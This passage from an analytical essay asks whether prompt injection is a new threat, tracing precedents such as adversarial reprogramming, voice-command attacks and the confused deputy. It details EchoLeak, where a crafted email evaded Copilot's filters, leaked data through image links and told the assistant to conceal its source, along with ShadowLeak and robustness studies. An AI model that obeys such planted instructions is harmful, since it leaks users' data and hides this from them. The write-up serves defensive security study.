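$$h_{\text{out}}\big(F(h_{\text{in}}(x))\big) \approx G(x)$$

*F* is the original classifier and *G* is the attacker's task. The function $h_{\text{in}}$ places the attacker's picture inside the pattern, and $h_{\text{out}}$ translates the classifier's label into the attacker's answer. The formula is close to the one for a takeover by prompt injection, because in both cases an addition to the input makes the model perform a different task.

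Researchers later made networks trained on photographs classify DNA sequences and the sentiment of text. For text classifiers, *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) replaced the pattern of pixels with a learned transformation of the token sequence.

According to earlier work summarized in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), adversarial reprogramming can succeed even if the attacker controls only a small part of the image, or can only send queries and read the answers. It usually fails on networks with random weights, which suggests that it exploits abilities the network learned in training. When examples of the new task are scarce, it can give better results than fine-tuning. So reprogramming, like prompting, is a useful technique as well as a possible attack.

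Reprogramming a classifier is the best precedent for replacing a model's task, but a poor one for the rest of prompt injection. The attacker needs access to the model's internals or a long series of queries to compute the pattern, which looks like noise to a person. He also uses the reprogrammed classifier on his own pictures, so he may be stealing computing time, but he doesn't change the labels that other people's photographs get.

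### Commands to voice assistants

Voice assistants accepted spoken commands years before chatbots could call tools. In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues produced distorted recordings that speech recognisers recognised as commands but people found hard or impossible to understand. They did this both with full knowledge of a recogniser and by treating it as a black box.

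In *DolphinAttack* (2017), Guoming Zhang and colleagues transmitted spoken commands as ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for people to hear. Microphone circuits distort such signals slightly, and the distortion recreates the original command inside the device. The attack worked on assistants including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. The researchers used it to start a video call on an iPhone and switch another phone to airplane mode.

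Hiding a command to a voice assistant in other audio takes expertise, but the assistant would also obey the command in plain speech. In April 2017, Burger King broadcast a television advertisement in which an actor asked Google's home speaker about the company's best-known burger. Speakers in viewers' homes read out an encyclopaedia entry in response. The advertisers needed to know the phrase that activates the speaker, but not how it recognises speech.

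Spoken commands are the closest precedent for indirect prompt injection. A stranger speaks a command, and the device carries it out with its owner's permissions, which makes the device a confused deputy. The attack doesn't depend on misclassification, since the device may recognize every word correctly.

The voice assistant's mistake was different, though. Its job was to obey speech, and it failed to check who was speaking. Its makers could address this by having it recognise the owner's voice or ask for confirmation before doing anything important. Recognising the sender solves only part of a mail agent's problem, because the owner may want it to summarise a message from someone whose orders it should never follow. The voice assistants of 2017 also had a limited set of functions, so a stranger could only choose among those.

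### Which categories NIST kept

If prompt injection were an old threat under a new name, official lists of attacks should need little revision. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues offers a way to check, because it gives each class of attack a code and lists attacks on predictive and generative systems separately. Five codes appear in both lists.

| Where the attack appears in the index | Classes of attack |
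|---|---|
| Both lists | Data poisoning, backdoor poisoning, targeted poisoning, membership inference, model poisoning through suppliers |
| Generative systems only | Prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, misaligned outputs, prompt extraction, leaking information from user interactions, training data attacks, data extraction, compromising connected resources |
| Predictive systems only | Evasion, black-box evasion, clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoors, two further entries for model poisoning, energy-latency attacks, model extraction, reconstruction, property inference |

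Most of the terms in the last row are variants of the four older families. In a clean-label attack, for example, the attacker plants training examples but can't choose their labels. An energy-latency attack slows a system down. NIST announced in June 2025 that it had found an error on the page where the index begins, so the exact counts may change.

Four of the five attack classes shared by the predictive and generative lists are forms of poisoning. The lists differ most on attacks made while a model is in use. Evasion, the central problem of the older field, appears only in the predictive list, and prompt injection appears only in the generative one.

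Someone who sees these as known threats could reply that NIST has merely renamed evasion. In some places, the labels do make the attacks look more different than they are. Data extraction from a language model clearly resembles reconstruction, and the generative list omits model extraction even though attackers can copy language models too. Vassilev and colleagues also point out that people use generative models for predictive tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, which exposes the models to ordinary evasion.

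But the index also sorts attacks by goal, and this difference is harder to dismiss. Evasion appears under only one goal, making the system give wrong results. Prompt injection appears under that goal and three others: making the system unavailable, extracting private information, and misusing the system against its owner's restrictions. An attacker can therefore use the same technique against a language model to pursue any of the four goals, while evading a classifier only produces a wrong label.

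### Two risk analyses by the same institute

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small American research group, analysed the risks of machine learning in 2020 and those of large language models in 2024. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divided a generic system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and identified 78 risks. Its ten most important risks began with adversarial examples and data poisoning. The rest included manipulation of systems that keep learning during use, compromised base models and leakage of confidential training data, as well as engineering faults such as results that nobody can reproduce.

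Google's neural translation system served as the real-world example of the scheme. It took in and returned free text and had an attention module, but it consisted of recurrent neural networks, an older design than the Transformer. Its task was always to translate, so a system could have an open interface and a form of attention without being a prompted model.

BIML presented the 2024 analysis as an adaptation of the earlier one and counted 81 risks. It reworked the earlier list of 78 for a more specific kind of system instead of simply adding three. McGraw has drawn attention to 23 risks inside the foundation model, the large pretrained "black box" that its users can't inspect.

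McGraw discussed much of the new top ten in an interview with Rik Farrow for USENIX, an association of computing researchers and engineers. Poisoned data and faults in how data is encoded remained on the list. Adversarial examples were replaced in first place by what BIML calls recursive pollution, in which models' mistakes spread across the web and end up in the training data of later models. Other entries were data sets too large to check, disputes over who owns the data, the use of language models for unsuitable purposes, and prompt manipulation.

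Several of these risks were on the full list of 2020 but not in the old top ten. One was what McGraw and colleagues called "looping", in which a model learns from its own output. They repeated a rumour that this had happened to Google Translate in its early days. They also warned that public data might include copyrighted material. Both risks moved up the list because developers had started to train on most of the public internet.

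Prompt manipulation has no such clear ancestor in the top ten of 2020. Adversarial examples come closest, but McGraw and colleagues described them as malicious inputs that cause a false prediction or categorisation. Another possible ancestor is manipulating a system that keeps learning. McGraw told Farrow that he regards prompting as a third stage of learning, after pretraining and fine-tuning, though it doesn't change the network deeply. If he is right, anyone who gets text into the prompt can influence a stage of learning, and prompt injection resembles a very fast form of poisoning that wears off when the text is gone. The comparison is helpful, but in 2020 an attacker had to nudge a system gradually through its inputs, and now a single sentence may be enough.

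The overlap between BIML's lists is weaker evidence for continuity than it looks, because the group deliberately started from its earlier work. Researchers who started with finished chatbots might have drawn up a very different list.

### What the precedents do not cover

The formal argument that prompt injection is evasion of $f_p$ is correct, but it applies too broadly. A database also responds to whatever text a visitor enters, so by the same reasoning SQL injection and almost any other attack that uses malicious input would count as evasion. A definition that broad would not help a defender choose a remedy, and SQL injection has a remedy that prompt injection lacks.

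The historical argument is better. Each feature of indirect prompt injection existed in some earlier attack, but no earlier attack had all of them.

| Attack | Uses ordinary language | Needs no study of the model or its task | Replaces the task | Affects somebody else's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good words in spam | Words, but not their meaning | No; the spammer needs word statistics or test messages | No | Yes |
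| Misleading sentence in a passage | Yes | No; the attacker must know the question | No | Yes |
| Adversarial reprogramming | No | No | Yes | No |
| Spoken command to an assistant | Yes, unless disguised | Yes, unless disguised | No; obeying speech is its task | Yes |
| Indirect prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A person who knows nothing about a model can replace its task by writing an ordinary sentence where the model will read it, and this remains without precedent. Reprogramming a photo classifier takes a specialist, who must compute a separate pattern for each task. The people who took over the Remoteli.io bot in 2022 made up new tasks as they went along and typed them into Twitter.

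This novelty comes from the model's ability to follow instructions, which photo classifiers and Google's translation system lacked. The precedents don't show whether that ability necessarily makes a model vulnerable, or whether the Transformer has anything to do with it.

Some might object that a new technique is not a new threat, because attackers still want the same things, such as a job interview or a place in somebody's inbox. This is a fair point when a prompted model is used as a classifier. If a screening system can only return one of three labels, the applicant wants a wrong label, and it makes little difference to the employer whether he got it with a keyword or an instruction. The lessons from spam filters then apply fairly directly. Attackers adapt, they do better with feedback, and a defence that works against last month's attacks may fail against next month's.

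It applies less well when the attacker wants the system to do something else. Lowd and Meek could measure an attack's strength by the number of added words because the filter had one task and gave each word a weight. Their remedy, retraining the filter, also depended on this, since words that help spam pass stop helping once spammers overuse them and the filter learns new weights. An instruction can be worded in countless ways, using words that are also common in legitimate mail. A filter that gave the words "please forward this" a high spam weight would block much ordinary correspondence.

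## The case that the danger comes from what the model is connected to

A request to forward mail is harmless if the system that reads it has no way to forward mail. The third answer is therefore to treat the model as another untrusted component and to consider what an attacker who controlled it could do with the system's permissions.

nccdavid's *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (2024), written for NCC Group, is an early statement of this view. It advises designers to treat the model itself as a possible attacker and to deny it anything they would deny an attacker. In one example, a model that compares financial records can read several customers' data at once, although each customer's own access is restricted. A customer who can steer the model may reach records the restriction was meant to protect.

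If *A* is the set of things an attacker can do without help, and *M* is the set of things the system can do while it processes his text, then taking over the model gains him at most

$$M \setminus A$$

which means everything in *M* that is not already in *A*. David C reaches the same limit when he equates the impact of prompt injection with the worst that could happen if the attacker had the system's tools in his own hands. The limit says nothing about how often attacks succeed. It assumes that one does.

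### A compiler that overwrote the bills

The idea of the confused deputy comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can execute. They could name a file where the compiler would write notes to help them find errors. Tymshare also had the compiler keep a statistics file on which features of the programming language people used. To let the compiler update that file, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in the compiler's directory.

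The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file where his notes should go. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's permissions and let it overwrite the bills with the notes.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part of the compiler that wrote the notes had been correct until Tymshare added the new permission. Making the compiler reject certain file names would not have worked, because customers had good reasons to write to other directories, some might have had legitimate access to this one, and the billing file was not the only sensitive file in it. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and no way to indicate which it was using. The engineers added a command for choosing between the two, but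 some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a kind of key that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A customer gives the compiler a capability for his notes file instead of the file's name. He has no capability for the billing file, so he can't give the compiler one. The compiler holds a separate capability for the statistics file.

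A mail agent is in a similar position, because it has its owner's permissions while it processes a stranger's text. Hardy's story also shows how a safe program can become unsafe without anybody changing it. A model that summarises mail may be harmless until somebody gives it permission to send mail.

### Whistling into the telephone

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, compared language models with old telephone networks in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls. The switching equipment received its commands as tones on the same line that carried callers' voices, so a caller could imitate the commands. John Draper discovered that a plastic whistle from a cereal box had the right pitch.

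AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but people could still look for new ways to imitate them. Signaling System 7, a redesign that became a standard in the 1980s, solved the problem by sending the commands over a separate channel, and whistling no longer had any effect. Engineers call the old arrangement in-band signalling. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, also compares language models with the old networks.

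Schneier doesn't think anyone can currently separate a language model's data from its commands, because people want what they write to change what the model does. He expects piecemeal defences, including ordinary access controls on who can use the model and what it can do. His comparison begins with a flaw in how models take instructions, but it leads to much the same advice as the third answer. In that comparison, someone who could imitate the tones could only make the switching equipment do what it could already do.

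### A deceived assistant

One reader of Schneier's essay asked whether anyone can trust a human assistant, who can also be tricked. By this comparison, prompt injection is a form of social engineering, which means getting access or information by deceiving people. Companies have never made their staff impossible to deceive, but they limit the damage one lie can do by capping how much money a single clerk can pay out and requiring a second signature for larger sums. They could put similar limits on what a model can do.

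Schneier replied that both kinds of assistant will make mistakes, but perhaps not the same ones, and that people have had millennia to learn about the human kind. Another reader gave the example of a stranger asking his assistant for the three most important emails of the past few days and telling her to erase all trace of the exchange. He expected her at worst to check with him first. Schneier's essay describes an AI assistant that receives a similar request by email and simply complies.

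The comparison also understates the scale of the problem. A lie that works on one clerk may fail on the next, but thousands of companies may use the same model, so a message that works against it at one company has a good chance of working at the others.

### One sentence in three systems

Suppose a stranger emails a company's finance director, and one sentence in the email asks the reader to find the latest takeover plans and send them to an outside address. To isolate the effect of what the model is connected to, assume that it always obeys.

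In the first system, the director pastes the message into a summariser that has no tools. The model has access only to the message, so it cannot find the plans or send them. The attacker can still control the summary. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) considers a hidden instruction that makes an email summariser show a malicious link. If the director clicks such a link, he may install malware or give away data.

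The second system can also search the director's mailbox. It finds the plans and puts them in its answer but can't send them anywhere, so at first only the director sees them. The theft succeeds if another part of the system lets the plans reach the attacker, for example through a link the director might click or a picture his browser loads from the attacker's server.

The third system can also send mail, so it sends the plans. In Schneier's example, the attacker also has the assistant delete the forwarded emails and his own message, which makes the theft hard to notice. The agent could also write to colleagues or the bank in the director's name.

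| System | Worst outcome | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser without tools | A false summary, or a link that leads to malware | The director must believe it or click |
| Assistant that can read the mailbox | Theft of anything in the mailbox | A way out through some other component |
| Agent that can also send mail | Theft, deletion if the agent has that permission, and fraud in the director's name | Nothing |

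An agent that can't send mail may still be able to leak data through web requests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user connected it to Gmail and the web. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and then visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the service's computers, so it might not show up in the user's browser or the company's monitoring. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

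### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, had a flaw of the second kind. Researchers at the firm Aim Security discovered it in January 2025, named it EchoLeak, and described it in Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

Only a company's employees could use its Copilot, but Copilot could search an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history. An outsider could get text to it by emailing the employee. The researchers wrote a long message covering many workplace topics, so that Copilot's search was likely to retrieve part of it when the employee asked an ordinary question. The software then put that part into the prompt along with internal documents.

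The message contained instructions to take the most sensitive information available and add it to a web address. Copilot could not send mail itself, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, so the researchers had it put the address into its answer as the location of a picture. The employee's browser would automatically try to load the picture and, in doing so, pass on the stolen information without anyone clicking.

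Microsoft had safeguards at several points along this route, and the researchers got past each one. A filter looked for instructions aimed at the AI, so they worded the email as instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but failed to recognise some ways of writing them. The browser loaded pictures only from approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams site, would fetch content from any address it was given. The email also said not to mention it, so the answer gave no sign of where the problem came from.

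The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had retrieved. Copilot could retrieve only what that employee had permission to see, so the attack didn't expose the company's whole archive at once. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more privileged one to reach protected data, which is how Hardy's compiler was misused.

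Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. SecurityWeek reported that customers did not have to do anything and that nobody is known to have used the attack against them. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing certain links and pictures from outside content and adding an option to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts.

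Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the usual severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows that the scores differed partly because Microsoft judged that the attack reached beyond the authority of the flawed component and the US database did not.

EchoLeak was a demonstration of data theft by researchers, and similar demonstrations already existed, although Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection weaponised to steal data from a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product, discovered in February 2024, in which an email made Copilot collect information from the inbox and hide it in a link that the user had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July, but EchoLeak later got data out of Copilot another way. Simon Willison wrote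 on his weblog (2025) that he had seen attacks of this type in a dozen products. He expects them wherever a system combines private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out.

EchoLeak depended on both old and new flaws. The faulty link removal and the overly permissive Teams service were ordinary software problems, and fixing either would have stopped the version that needed no click. But neither would have exposed the documents if Copilot had not acted on the email. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is short-sighted to focus on injection, which it counts as the first of seven stages in an attack. Later stages include gaining privileges, staying in the system and spreading to others, and defenders have another chance to interrupt the attack at each one.

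### Old flaws in new products

Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses before others do, had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. From this work, Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that language models amplify existing security risks and add new ones. They complain that discussions of AI security often overlook the existing risks.

One of their cases was an AI application for processing videos that relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker who uploaded a specially made file could make the application send requests to internal parts of the system. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network, and did not have to change the model. Moia and colleagues mention a similar problem in ChatGPT, where a fault in open-source software exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details.

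The red team also used indirect prompt injection in various tests to change models' behaviour and extract private data. In one operation, the testers used prompts to discover the names of internal functions, then planted an instruction that made the model write a program to call them. Running that program gave the testers private user data. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output and may reveal any private information in that input. They also observe that the same model poses much more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

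These tests show that both kinds of flaw matter, but not how common each is. The security company Trend Micro attempted a count in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*. In January 2026, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues searched the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and identified 6,086 related to AI from 2018 to 2025, including 2,130 from 2025. The ten most common types were all familiar software weaknesses. The most common was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code to run in another person's browser. Others included missing permission checks and failures to validate input.

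This doesn't mean that nearly all flaws in AI products are ordinary ones. Only 664 of the 6,086 entries, about 11%, recorded the type of weakness, and the top ten types account for at most 48% of those 664. About half of all the entries concern graphics processors, other hardware, and their drivers, and have little to do with a model's input. The team also used a language model to decide which entries were related to AI.

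Such a count can also miss prompt injection. EchoLeak is described in its catalogue entry as "AI command injection" but is filed under the general category of injection, which is much older than language models. Other cases may never reach the catalogue. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found them less consistent about accepting reports of flaws in the models themselves, such as prompt injection.

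Much of the software that connects models to tools uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. Girnus and colleagues found 95 vulnerabilities in MCP servers in 2025 and none in 2024. More than 60% of them were injection flaws, mostly the old kind in which a program executes text as a command. Connecting a model to a tool can therefore create an ordinary vulnerability as well as increase the damage from prompt injection.

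### A deputy that may stay confusable

Hardy could fix his deputy, the compiler, because it used its two authorities in different parts of its code. A programmer could attach one capability to the part that wrote statistics and another to the part that wrote the customer's notes. A mail agent, however, computes a command to forward a message from the owner's request and the stranger's text together. No line of code shows whose request led to the command, so a programmer has nowhere to attach the right authority.

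Capabilities could still limit which mailboxes the agent reads and whom it writes to. But an owner who wants it to answer anyone with a reasonable question has to let it write to addresses it finds in the mail, and one of those may be the attacker's.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike a classical confused deputy, which engineers can fix. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

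Bullwinkel and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect engineers to largely contain prompt injection, as they have the buffer overflow, in which a program receives more data than it has room for and ends up executing some of it. Buffer overflows caused great trouble in the early 2000s, and engineers have since added several layers of defence against them. But David C counts buffer overflows among the flaws where engineers can enforce a boundary between data and instructions. Without such a boundary, layers of defence may work less well against prompt injection.

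The third answer can also make the model seem less important than it is. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that Microsoft's larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, and they think this may also make a model easier to jailbreak. A small model may be immune to instructions in an encoding it can't read. An operator can therefore change the risk by replacing the model, even if the connections stay the same.

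A system can also have authority without tools. The CV screener that returned only a score had no mailbox or browser, but it could keep a good applicant from getting an interview because the employer acted on its scores. A list of the software's permissions would not include that power. Counting people's trust as a form of authority would let the third answer cover this case, but it risks making the answer true by definition, since almost any harm would then show that somebody had given the system too much authority.

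The advice to deny a model anything one would deny an attacker is also hard to follow. No company would give an attacker access to its finance director's mailbox, so the advice, taken literally, would rule out the mail agent.

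## Does the architecture itself matter? Like-for-like comparisons

Operators can do less about the architecture than about the other three layers where something may have changed, so it matters whether the Transformer itself causes prompt injection. If the Transformer were enough to cause it, every model built on it, including a spam filter built on BERT, would obey text planted in its input. If prompt injection required a Transformer, models with other architectures would ignore planted text even after their developers had trained them to follow instructions.

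Using the Transformer architecture is clearly not enough to make a system follow instructions hidden in its input. A BERT-style spam filter has the same fixed task as older filters. Training on labelled emails teaches it to recognise spam, not to carry out requests, so a hidden request for the label "not spam" can affect the result only in the way any other added words might.

It is harder to test whether the Transformer is necessary, because nearly all models that follow instructions well are Transformers. Most available experiments test only whether a Transformer is easier to fool than a model of another design under the same attack. They mostly concern evasion, not prompt injection, but a general weakness in attention should show up in evasion too. A fair comparison needs two models of similar size, trained similarly on similar data.

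### Vision Transformers and convolutional networks

A vision Transformer cuts a picture into small squares and treats each one as a token. The main alternative is the convolutional network, an older design that applies small filters across the picture and so works mostly with neighbouring pixels.

Early results favoured the Transformer. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) attacked published Transformers and convolutional networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of attack programs. When the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, one vision Transformer still recognised 48.1% of the pictures, compared with 13.2% for a variant of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. But 0.001 is about a quarter of one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, so saving the picture in that format would erase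 the change. At a limit of 0.01, every model scored about 0%.

The team traced the difference to fine detail by restricting the attacker first to fine patterns, such as sharp edges, and then to coarse ones. At the 0.01 limit, another vision Transformer recognised 33.4% of the pictures with fine changes, and the ResNet variant recognised 3.3%. Against coarse changes, the ResNet variant did slightly better, with 59.0% to the Transformer's 55.8%.

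Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, allowed larger changes, of about 8 steps for small pictures and 16 for large ones. They found neither design more robust when the attacker knew the model. Two of their six attacks reduced the accuracy of every network tested to 0%.

In tests, attacks often failed to carry over between convolutional networks and vision Transformers. Pictures altered to fool one large convolutional network fooled a vision Transformer less than 16% of the time. In the other direction, the rate was between 34% and 48%. An attacker who can't examine the model therefore benefits from knowing its architecture, and a defender can make attacks harder by running two different designs side by side.

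Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that earlier studies had compared large Transformers with small convolutional networks and trained them differently. They compared ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) with DeiT-S, a vision Transformer (about 22 million). On unaltered images, ResNet-50 was 76.9% accurate and DeiT-S 76.8%. When AutoAttack was allowed to change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its full range, it reduced the accuracy of both to zero.

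The team then gave both networks adversarial training, which uses altered pictures as training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

For each picture *x* with correct label *y*, a program looks for the change *δ* (delta), within the limit ε, that makes the model's error *L* as large as possible. Training then adjusts the parameters *θ* to minimize the average of these errors. At first, the Transformer came out well ahead of ResNet-50. Changing ResNet-50's activation function, a simple calculation that a network applies to each number between layers, eliminated the gap. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, while Transformers use GELU, which is smooth.

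| Network after adversarial training | Activation function | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 35.50% |

GELU has nothing to do with attention, and a convolutional network can use it just as well.

Differences in training also explained a larger gap. When an attack covered up to a tenth of each picture with patterned patches, the Transformer recognised 47.7% of the pictures and ResNet-50 recognised 19.7%. Only the Transformer had been trained on pictures that a program had distorted, blended or pasted together. After similar training, ResNet-50 reached 52.4%.

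Bai and colleagues still found the Transformer better at recognising unusual pictures not designed to fool it, such as blurred or stylised ones, and they attributed this to its attention-like structure. Attention may therefore help a model handle such pictures without helping it resist attacks.

In a later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues replied that a single training method can favour one design, so they preferred to compare published models, each tuned by its own developers. Results from Bai and colleagues lend this some support. When they trained the Transformer by the usual method for convolutional networks, its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 6.6 percentage points and it became easier to attack. No method suits both designs equally well, so a perfectly fair comparison may be impossible. But neither group found the Transformer easier to attack than the convolutional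 network.

### BERT and the text classifiers before it

Attacks on text classifiers usually replace a few words with similar ones until the label changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) tried one such attack on BERT and on two older designs, a convolutional network and an LSTM, which is a recurrent network that processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary. Shao and colleagues list six studies of attacks on Transformers for text, including this one, and report that the Transformers usually resisted better than the older designs.

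These comparisons were far from like-for-like. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) compared a BERT with 12 layers and 110 million parameters to an LSTM with one layer of 150 units. BERT was pretrained on a huge amount of unlabelled text, while the LSTM started with ready-made vectors for individual words. Before any attack, BERT labelled 89.60% of a set of short film reviews correctly and the LSTM 82.47%. Mahmood and colleagues mention two explanations for the better resistance of Transformers to attacks on text. One is a theoretical argument that attention limits the effect of small changes, and the other is that pretraining provides the protection. An experiment that changes both attention and pretraining can't separate their effects.

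The attacks themselves are also questionable, because they may not preserve the text's meaning as they should. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-replacement attacks on BERT, partly by asking people to judge the replacements, and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed changed the meaning. By training on similar examples and then adding a processing step, they reduced the success rates of the best attacks to below 5%. A comparison based on such attacks partly measures how well each model copes with garbled sentences.

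The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of model. *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) tested attacks on BERT and four related Transformers that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. An attack that could replace words fairly freely succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. In one example it changed "suspense" to "screenplay", which made the review less coherent. An attack limited to a fixed list of replacements succeeded 10% to 40% of the time against the same models. Every rate in the study is a multiple of 10%, which suggests it used very few reviews.

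### Changing the training or the output of the same Transformer

Another approach is to keep the architecture fixed and change something else. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*. They used word-replacement attacks on three families of Transformers (T5, OPT and Llama) fine-tuned to classify text. The attacker had full access to the models.

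Their results vary widely among Transformers. On IMDB film reviews, the attack succeeded 64% to 95% of the time against the T5 models, but only 15% to 23% of the time against the OPT models. T5 has one part that processes the input and another that writes the answer, while OPT uses the same part for both. This difference doesn't fully explain the result, because on a set of news articles the attack succeeded less often against a T5 model with 3 billion parameters (21.0%) than against an OPT model of similar size (23.4%).

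Yang and colleagues also tested the OPT models with two kinds of output. In one version, the model wrote the word "positive" or "negative", choosing from its whole vocabulary. In the other, a small classification stage returned one of two labels, as in a BERT-style classifier. For the smallest model, the classification stage raised the attack's success rate from 23.0% to 31.5%. For the largest, it made little difference, with rates of 15.0% and 16.4%. The team thinks their attack program could more easily find the most damaging change when there were only two possible outputs.

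Yang and colleagues tested the effect of training by comparing T5 with Flan-T5, which is the same model after instruction tuning on more than a thousand tasks. At three of the four sizes up to 3 billion parameters, the tuned version was easier to fool. At 3 billion, the attack's success rate rose from 64.4% to 74.9%. The altered reviews contained no instructions, so the models were not misled by following commands in the text. They suspect that the tuning tasks included texts much like the film reviews, which may have made it easier to find the words that mattered most. The comparison covers only one attack on one set of reviews, but both models had the same architecture, unlike in most studies.

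### Seven language models and a set of decision trees

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) compared language models with classifiers that have no attention. Both label records of network connections as normal or as some type of attack. Each record consists mainly of numbers, such as the bytes sent and the length of the connection.

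The two conventional classifiers were a small neural network and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. Each branch of a tree compares one number with a threshold. Both classifiers worked directly with the numbers, while the seven language models received them in a short written description.

Li first trained a separate set of decision trees to stand in for the targets. A program then looked for changes that would fool this substitute, altering only the numbers a real attacker controls, such as how much he sends. Every target received the same altered records. The table shows how often the alterations changed a correct label, averaged over limits on the size of the changes, from very small to very large.

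| Data set | Language models (average) | LightGBM | Small neural network | Language models relative to LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% | 7.2 times |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1% | 47.8% | 22.2% | 1.4 times |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3% | 32.7% | 6.4% | 0.9 times |
| NSL-KDD | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.9% | 0.9 times |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8% | 44.1% | 3.9% | 0.7 times |

The language models were much more vulnerable than LightGBM on one data set and less vulnerable on another. Their architecture was the same on both, so it can't explain the difference by itself. The small neural network looks safest, but Li warns that changes designed to fool decision trees may transfer badly to it. Those changes should work well against LightGBM, which uses decision trees, and this makes the factor of 7.2 more striking.

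A further test suggests that the written description was part of the problem. On RT-IoT2022, the planned changes altered 60.7% of one language model's correct labels, while random changes to the same numbers, within the same limit, altered 45.2%, so much of the weakness was sensitivity to any change in the numbers. When Li presented the same records in JSON, a common data format, the planned changes did no better than random ones.

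Similarly, rounding the numbers cut the attack's success against LightGBM by more than half on two data sets. Against language models, it helped only slightly on one data set, and on the other it did more harm than good when the attacker could make only small changes. A defence that works well for decision trees may therefore fail once somebody replaces the trees with a language model.

Li suggests two reasons for the language models' weakness on some data sets. A small change to a number can alter several tokens, and attention can spread the effect of one changed value to the representations of all the others. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. Li did not run the obvious control, a Transformer that takes the numbers directly as input.

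This is a single-author preprint, and Li tested altered records, not real traffic. Some of the altered records could not occur in practice, because they contain fractions of a packet or averages that contradict the totals. On one data set, rounding such values to whole numbers reduced the success rate by about a quarter when the limit was large. Li also didn't check whether an altered attack would still do what the attacker wanted.

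### Overwriting Mamba's memory

Mamba, introduced in 2023, is one of the main alternatives to the Transformer for language. A Transformer keeps a separate vector for every earlier token and can go back to any of them. Mamba keeps only a running summary of fixed size, called the hidden state, which makes long texts much cheaper to process. At each token it updates the summary and uses it to compute an output:

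$$h_t = A_t\, h_{t-1} + B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\, h_t$$

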